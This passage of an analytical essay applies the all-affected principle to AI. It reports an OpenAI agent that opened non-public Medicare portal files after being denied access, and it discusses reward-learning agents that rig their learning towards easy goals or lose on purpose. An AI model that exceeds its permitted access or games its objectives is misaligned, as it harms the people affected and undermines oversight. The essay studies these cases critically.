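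Inherited rules can still be hard to remove, or "sticky", as Gosseries calls them. A constitution may require a large majority for any change, and a country that repudiates an old foreign debt will have to deal with living creditors. But in each case living people keep the rule in force, so on the all-subjected principle earlier generations did not need the consent of later ones.

Gosseries does not count this in the principle's favour. A law that forbids people to visit an island restricts them less than destroying the island would, but only the law subjects them to a rule. He finds it strange that we might need democratic legitimacy to regulate the colour of future ice creams but not to decide whether humanity will survive. Effects that large would call for giving future people some part in the decision, if that were possible.

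Gosseries changed his position in a later book on intergenerational justice. According to Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, he now holds that today's decisions do govern future people. The standard of democratic legitimacy therefore applies, but it cannot be met because future people cannot authorise what we do now.

Beckman rejects both steps. He argues that imposing burdens on people is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing them. Governing depends instead on *de facto* authority, which means roughly that people actually treat someone's directives as binding, and he thinks one generation is unlikely ever to have it over another. He also doubts that authorisation is necessary for legitimacy, because a person may sometimes represent others by democratic standards even if they never appointed her. Joy for Children, the Ugandan organisation, spoke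 for the girls along the road to Fort Portal in something like this way. But the girls could have objected if it had misrepresented them, and the case of the unborn is harder for Beckman because they cannot object.

If Gosseries is right about authorisation, no new institution could make long-term decisions legitimate towards future people, and we can only try to treat them justly. If Beckman is right, a spokesperson for them might add some legitimacy, provided they have a claim to it. Emmelhainz (2018), in the draft manuscript *Intergenerational legitimacy and environmental politics*, thinks they do, because we govern future members of our own political community whenever we can reasonably predict how our decisions will affect them. He concludes that decisions that ignore them are partly illegitimate, and that experts who represent their interests make democracy more complete. This is a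 much broader notion of governing than Beckman, or Gosseries in his earlier work, allows. A farmer who exhausts the soil also affects later people predictably, but we would not say that he governs them.

### Letting later generations judge

Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, and later Andrew Dobson, suggested reserving seats in legislatures for representatives of future people, and Tyler John and William MacAskill have proposed a separate legislative house for future generations. Tännsjö objects in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that such representatives would not be accountable to the people they claim to represent. Later generations could provide some of that accountability by judging what earlier generations did.

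Jefferson suggested a drastic version of this in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He argued that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, when, by his calculation, most of the adults who had adopted it would be dead. If Americans had followed this rule since 1788, they would have renewed or replaced their Constitution twelve times by now. Madison feared that the rule would create constant uncertainty, and answered that people must be presumed to consent tacitly to the constitution they inherit unless they act to change it.

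Under a milder rule, New York asks its voters every twenty years whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution, and in 2017 they refused by a large margin. Like the Stockholm referendum, such a vote matters because people can say no, but it authorises only what comes after it.

A later verdict can penalise decision-makers only while they are alive, which favours judging early, while the generations still overlap. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law violated fundamental rights. The law allowed so much pollution before 2030 that it would leave little room for gradual cuts afterwards, which threatened the future freedom of the people who had sued. They could complain while parliament still had time to change the law, but people born in 2100 will not have that chance.

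### What later acceptance can justify

Tacit assent, as Madison described it, is the usual substitute for a vote, but it is weak evidence of approval. David Hume compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, although he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Zurn notes that people may obey the law because emigrating would be too burdensome. Many of the strongest opponents of American independence did leave, so their descendants are not among those whose acceptance we now observe.

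Later people may also owe their existence to the decision. Any major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so over time it changes who is born. Derek Parfit, whom Tännsjö quotes, thought that after three centuries a community might contain nobody who would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly and people in 2400 live shorter lives as a result. Tännsjö argues that if their lives are still worth living, they have no complaint on their own behalf, since a safer policy would have meant that other people lived instead. He still thinks the careless policy is wrong, but he would explain why without saying that it wronged anyone in particular.

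On this argument, a lack of protest from later people is very weak evidence of legitimacy. Almost any policy that leaves later people with tolerable lives would pass this test, including many that nobody would defend. Explicit approval is not much better evidence if people give it out of gratitude for being alive. Most Americans today would not exist if the colonies had remained British, so they cannot compare independence with how their own lives would have gone without it. They can still condemn what the founders did, as a woman may be glad to have been born and still condemn the forced marriage from which she descends.

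Tännsjö's argument does not apply to people who were already alive when the founders acted. An enslaved woman in Virginia in 1787 would have existed whichever constitution the delegates chose. Their choice could make her life better or worse, and she had as much at stake as anyone at the convention. Her complaint doesn't depend on who would have been born under a different constitution, and her descendants cannot withdraw it for her by approving of the Constitution they now live under.

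## Could an AI revise whose values it weighs after seeing whom it affected?

The delegates who wrote the US Constitution decided whose votes to count, and most of the people they left out died before anyone corrected the decision. People who build an AI to act on human wishes also have to decide whose wishes to count before they switch it on. But the AI would keep running, and it might notice that it had affected people whose wishes it was ignoring and begin to count them. Researchers have asked whose wishes a very powerful AI should serve and have studied what goes wrong when a machine can influence the goals it is learning. They do not discuss the all-affected principle, so the links this section draws between it and their work are reconstructions.

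### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which concerns a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. It begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so someone who hands him box A does what he asked but does not help him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean the choice Fred would make if he knew better.

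The AI would estimate what everybody would want if they knew the missing facts, had longer to think, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent more time growing up together. It would act only where these idealised wishes agree. Agreement would depend on how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and settled wish held by 10 per cent of people might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also suggested, more tentatively, that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about.

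He meant this only as a starting procedure. Once the AI had a good estimate of what humankind wants, it would ask which procedure humankind would like it to follow, and the answer could replace the original entirely.

The *extrapolation base* is the set of people whose idealised wishes the AI works out and serves. Yudkowsky included everyone then alive, about six billion people. He thought the programmers had no claim to a bigger vote than anyone else, and he wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. To test this, he imagined terrorists building the same AI and asked what advice he would give them. Neither side could persuade the other to leave itself out, so the most either could ask was that the other include the whole world.

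He gave further reasons on a later web page, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. He would leave out other mammals partly because their idealised wishes might be horrifying, and partly because they cannot support the project, oppose it or get angry at people who ignore them. He would leave out the dead because "people who are still alive" is a simple line that everyone in current politics can agree on without bargaining. Young children and remote tribes who have never heard of AI cannot take part in politics either, but he would include them because ignoring living people seems worse than ignoring dead ones, and because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes.

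These reasons support different conclusions. The ability to object is a form of bargaining power, which should not decide who counts under the all-affected principle. Being present in the future is close to a test of affectedness, but a child born the day after the programmers switch on the AI would meet it just as well. Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that some key decisions rightly belong to the people alive now, because later generations will grow out of the present one.

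A reader's comment on the Arbital page disputes that the living are an obvious group to settle on. Others could propose every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, every human who has ever lived, or the people who would have existed in future generations, and the commenter thinks none of these stands out enough to end the argument. Equal weights may also fail to prevent a conflict, because they would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

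### Can the base admit others?

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky says it can. The programmers would start with the people alive at the time, and the majority's idealised wishes would decide whether the procedure's next rewrite of itself extended citizenship to chimpanzees. In a mailing-list message that June, Yudkowsky added that the collective volition might change its own procedure or choose to write something other than an AI.

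His main argument for starting narrow is that the members can correct the mistake of leaving animals out. If people would conclude, after learning more and thinking longer, that animals deserve a say, their idealised wishes already include that conclusion and the AI will act on it. If the programmers instead include animals at the start and this turns out to be wrong, the animals' wishes will help decide what happens next, and it may be too late to remove them. He also thinks a small minority who care strongly about animals could be enough to protect them, since most people would gain little from hurting them.

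The same freedom lets the members shut people out. Yudkowsky imagines that 80 per cent of humanity turn out to be selfish even after the AI has idealised their wishes. They might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent, or to let anyone with a powerful enough computer create conscious beings and torture them. He calls this a real possibility but refuses to rule it out in the code, because a programmer who did so would be deciding for everyone. He also says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

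He offers one safeguard, a Last Judge who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He worries that even this might give the past a veto over the future, since a white American of 1800 who could see the year 2000 might have recoiled from interracial marriage. His later Arbital page describes a longer check, in which the idealised wishes of the people who contributed to the project decide whether to accept the result for everyone. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore others if given unchecked power. Outsiders would have no vote in this check, and the artificial beings who might suffer would have no vote at any stage, because they do not exist yet.

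Before acting, Yudkowsky's AI would search for things that people are going to regret and treat the predicted regret as a reason to choose differently. As he puts it, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". If this worked, nobody would need to wait for an illness to appear on a plateau, because everyone there would be in the base and the AI would have looked for the danger. But the search covers only the regrets of people in the base, so animals and artificial minds would benefit from it only if humans would come to regret how they had treated them.

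That offers some protection. People who knew everything the AI knew would know about the harm, unlike the voters of 1787 or the planners of the Ugandan road. But people can know about a harm without caring about it, and the delegates of 1787 knew that slaves existed.

### Three ways to set the base

Yudkowsky's design lies between two simpler ones. A *fixed base* never changes. A *self-widening base*, like his, admits others if its present members would want that. A *rule-updated base* follows a rule that the designers write in advance, for example that anyone the AI turns out to have affected gains a say in its later decisions. (The labels are only for convenience.)

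| Design | Who decides about newcomers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed base | nobody | outsiders matter only if members care about them |
| Self-widening base | the members' idealised wishes | members judge the exclusions they benefit from |
| Rule-updated base | a rule written beforehand | the AI may avoid triggering the rule |

A rule-updated base seems like the natural way to build the all-affected principle into a machine, because it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the people already in the base and it uses evidence that nobody had when the AI started. But it works badly if the AI can anticipate the rule.

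Suppose the AI scores the future by the wishes of its present base, the people whose values it now weighs. Option A is worth 10 to the base and also brings clean water to eight outsiders. Once affected, the eight gain a say, and they use it in ways that lower A's value to the present base by 6. Option B is worth 7 to the base and affects nobody else. The AI scores A at 10 − 6 = 4 and B at 7, so it picks B, and the outsiders go without clean water because receiving it would have given them a say.

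An AI with a fixed base would have picked A, by 10 to 7. The eight would have gotten the water without having a say. In this case, the rule meant to include outsiders leaves them worse off than a rule that excludes them.

The designers could instead tell the AI to score each option by the wishes of everyone who would be in the base afterwards. If the water and the say are together worth 2 to each of the eight, A now scores 4 + 16 = 20 and wins easily. But the AI can then raise its score by choosing whom to affect. Suppose two wells would be equally useful to the present base, but one would bring in eight people with modest wishes and the other eight people who want a great deal. The AI would dig the first because modest wishes are easier to satisfy.

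Another fix is to give a say only to people the AI has harmed, which fits Lagerspetz's view that only harm creates a right to take part. The AI would then lose nothing by bringing the water. Having to give a say to people it harms would also discourage it from harming them, much as economists expect having to pay compensation to discourage harm. But the AI would still do better, by its present score, if nobody discovered the harm.

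### Agents that influence what they learn to value

The trouble in these examples is a case of a general problem that Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse mathematically in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. A *reward function* scores everything that might happen, and the agent tries to get a high score. Often nobody can write down a good reward function, so designers have the agent learn one from people. If the agent learns and acts at the same time, its actions can affect what it learns, and it may steer its learning towards whichever reward function is easiest to satisfy.

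Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and decides by asking one parent. A banker scores 10 and a doctor 1. If the parents agree on a career but the child doesn't know which, asking either one reveals a fact. The paper calls this process *uninfluenceable*, because the right reward function depends on how the world is and not on what the child does. The process is *riggable* if the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, because the child can then choose the career by choosing whom to ask.

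Some processes fall between the two because they are *unriggable* but still open to influence. Suppose each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. The child cannot change the odds by choosing which parent to ask, but the choice may change the answer. In general, a process is unriggable if the reward function the agent ends up with is the same on average whatever the agent does. In symbols, if e(h) is the average reward function after a history h of actions and observations, then the sum of P(h | π) e(h) over all histories must not depend on the agent's policy π.

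A riggable agent will give up value to get the answer it prefers. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whether the right career is banker or doctor. The child still asks her, because doing so leads to the career where points are easy to earn. The child then scores 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple software agents on a grid of twelve squares, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, and a parent on either side. Each move subtracted 0.1 points. In one version, both parents would say doctor. An agent that asked would then have to pursue the stethoscope, worth 1 point. If it asked neither parent, its reward was split evenly between the two careers, which made the money worth 5. The agent learned to go straight for the money without asking, which earned it 4.9 points by its own measure but −0.1 on the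 correct reward function.

In another version, the mother was certain to say banker and the father doctor, and only the mother's answer counted. The agent still made a detour to ask her, and finished with 9.5 points when it could have had 9.9. When either parent might give either answer, it asked the father because he was nearer. These experiments illustrate the mathematics but do not show how often large AI systems behave this way.

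An AI that counts outsiders only once somebody has proved that it affected them is like the agent that avoided its parents. In the quarry example, geologists might put the chance of pollution for the 40 villagers downstream at one in ten. If the AI gives the village no weight until a test proves the danger, it can keep the weight at zero by not testing. If it instead weighs each villager by the probability that the quarry threatens her, as Arrhenius suggests, the village starts with a combined weight of 4. A test has a one in ten chance of raising the weight to 40 and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the average is still 4. The AI therefore cannot expect to shrink the village's influence by testing or by refusing to test.

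So Arrhenius's proposal, which he made for other reasons, makes the size of the village's vote unriggable. That is an advantage, but it does not stop every manipulation, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess example. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it earns the point if its side loses. White and Black are each still as likely as before to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the change anyway, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Similarly, an AI that could not change how many outsiders it admits might still swap a demanding village for a contented one.

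### Remedies, and what they cost

Armstrong and colleagues' main remedy is to make the agent learn from a hypothetical situation that it cannot influence. If people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. If they tell it to maximise the reward that someone *would* have written had they never switched it on, writing the note does not change its goal. Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable in this way, by fixing a default policy and having the agent learn what it would have learned by following that policy. In the experiments, the agent whose default was to ask the mother did at least as well as the ordinary agent in every version.

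The remedy removes the AI's reason to avoid the eight outsiders, but whether they count depends on which default the designers choose. If the default is to affect nobody, the outsiders never gain a say, and the AI brings the water because A scores 10 and B scores 7. If the default is option A, they gain a say whichever option the AI picks. Assuming that their say still lowers the base's score by 6, A then scores 4 and B scores 1, so the AI brings the water and also hears from them.

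Arrhenius's test compares the options with one another and gives the same result without a default. The outsiders have something at stake in the choice between A and B, so they have a claim even if the AI picks B and leaves them alone. Arrhenius's test would also include people missing from a list drawn up afterwards, such as those on the coast whom the rejected nuclear test would have harmed.

| When the eight outsiders gain a say | Score for A | Score for B | The AI picks | The outsiders get |
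|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 7 | A | water only |
| Only if the AI actually affects them | 4 | 7 | B | neither |
| If either option would affect them | 4 | 1 | A | water and a say |

This works only if someone other than the AI writes the list of options. If the AI can drop A before it compares anything, only B remains, the outsiders have nothing at stake, and the AI scores 7. A very capable AI would consider and discard thousands of possible actions that no human saw. Designers could require it to count everyone whom a discarded action would have helped, but they would then face Goodin's conclusion that virtually everyone is affected by virtually everything.

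Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process therefore needs its designers to settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This drawback matters more here than it did for their agents, because planners fail to settle such things, which is why complaints panels and late consultations exist. An AI could try to steer any hearing that can change its goals, but a base that it cannot influence may also be closed to an affected person with a good argument that nobody anticipated. Armstrong and colleagues hope that later research will find compromises that are almost unriggable and easier to change.

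### Counting people later and repairing the harm

Adding someone to the base changes what the AI will do next but does not repair what it has already done to her. Suppose an AI serving 1,000 people pollutes the water of 40 outsiders and then admits them. They now make up less than 4 per cent of the base. If the AI only counted votes, the others could reject a costly clean-up. Yudkowsky's scheme would also count how strongly the 40 want it, so they might win. But a claim to redress rests on the harm, so it should not depend on winning a vote.

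Paying for the damage and changing nothing else is also not enough, because the villagers would have clean water but no protection against the AI's next project. The Marshall Islanders received money but, unlike the downwinders, had no vote in the legislature that could grant them more.

Neither response helps when the harm is irreversible. A person whom the AI has killed can't use a say in its later decisions, and compensation can reach only her relatives. She also drops out of Yudkowsky's base, which includes only living people. He argues that the idealised wishes of the living could always choose to include the dead, and that the dead will not rise to rebuke anyone for leaving them out. This is reasonable for people who died long before the AI existed, but uncomfortable for people whom the AI itself killed. If a rule admitted only surviving victims, killing someone would constrain the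 AI's later decisions less than injuring her.

An AI can also make irreversible changes to itself. Yudkowsky notes that a procedure that weighs everyone's wishes together can later give each person control of her own affairs, but that this change cannot be undone, because no one would then have the power to rewrite the whole. He concludes that the starting procedure should not already have taken any one-way step. A vote to close the base would be such a step. If the members voted to exclude artificial minds permanently, later evidence that those minds could suffer would not be able to change that decision.

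When an AI should find out whom an action affects therefore depends on whether it can undo the action. If it can, a reversible trial like Stockholm's may be the best way to find out. If it cannot, it has to identify those people before acting, and any doubt about who is missing is a reason to wait. Yudkowsky's suggestion that stopping something should need less agreement than starting it would have the same effect, provided somebody in the base knows enough to object.

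### Who counts for a system in use

No AI in use today has an extrapolation base. The closest equivalent is the document a developer publishes to describe whose wishes and interests its models should take into account. For the Claude models, this is *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training.

The document distinguishes *principals*, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from others whose interests it should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses and developers who build on its models, and the people who use them. Someone's role in the conversation determines which of these they are. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent that side's interests.

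This resembles the distinction Miller and Valentini draw between a right to take part in a decision and a claim to have one's interests considered. An affected outsider's wellbeing can matter without anyone adding her to a list, but she can't give instructions. If she emails a complaint about something Claude did and a user shows it to Claude, Claude should treat any instructions in it as information, not commands. This is sensible protection against strangers who want to hijack the system, but it treats a victim's demand the same way as a fraudster's.

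The outsider's status could change if Anthropic rewrote the document. The company expects to do so as its understanding improves, and admits that parts of its current thinking may later look "perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". This commits it to learning from later evidence, but gives affected people no part in the revision. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi would like a promise that the document's main author and the latest Claude model will always be consulted on changes, and that Anthropic will say publicly if it overrides them. That would involve more parties in the process, but not the people outside the company whom the models have affected.

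Anthropic also asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other values, because training is imperfect and people must be able to find and correct mistakes. This keeps revision possible, which would not be assured if the people whose values counted could vote to admit no one else. People with the proper authority over the model would make the corrections, but they would first need to learn whom it had harmed.

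Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it. Rules written for products also may not cover what a system does before release. In June 2026, an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models entered an Australian government website during an OpenAI evaluation.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set an AI agent to research medical spending. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. This one looked for figures on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After it was denied access to some information, it opened non-public files without permission. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file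 names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, since released by the Australian government, that show how long the news took to spread. The dates in the table are Australian, and it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent gained access.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
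|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
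| 24 September | The public hears of it | 97 |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. The company had begun reviewing billions of past runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It then waited about four weeks before telling anyone in Australia, and wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The government added another two weeks. During that time, the security chief of the agency that the agent had entered planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

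Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the people concerned, but had since learned that it was better to tell them something incomplete.

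The scale of the search partly explains the delay but doesn't excuse it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. It was spending over US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents with its models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the review reaches back to November 2025, so some organisations may learn about a breach a year or more after it happened.

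In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon describes alarms that now go off during tests if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. These let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours. An AI's actions leave a more complete record than fallout does, and nobody has to wait decades for an illness to show who was affected. But the developer holds that record, just as the American task force kept most of the records of the Bravo test.

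Officials, reporters and OpenAI discussed the incident as a matter of computer security and late disclosure, not democratic inclusion. Nobody suggested that Australians should have had a say in the evaluation. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively small, and the people most clearly made worse off were perhaps the researchers and academics who had used the portal before the agency took it offline.

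The case is useful here mainly because it shows how slowly information moved. Any rule that admits people to an AI's base once its effects are known depends on somebody discovering those effects and reporting them. An agent that made one important decision a day would have made 83 of them before the first email reached Australia. This was an easy case, because the agent's own records showed which website it had entered and a single agency ran that website. Tracing people who lost a job or a loan because of an AI's decisions would take much longer.

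Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents. The government is considering it and plans a law on AI safety for 2027. A duty to report would probably cut the delay from months to days for organisations whose systems an agent has entered. Someone would still have to work out which people depended on those systems and what the agent had done to them.
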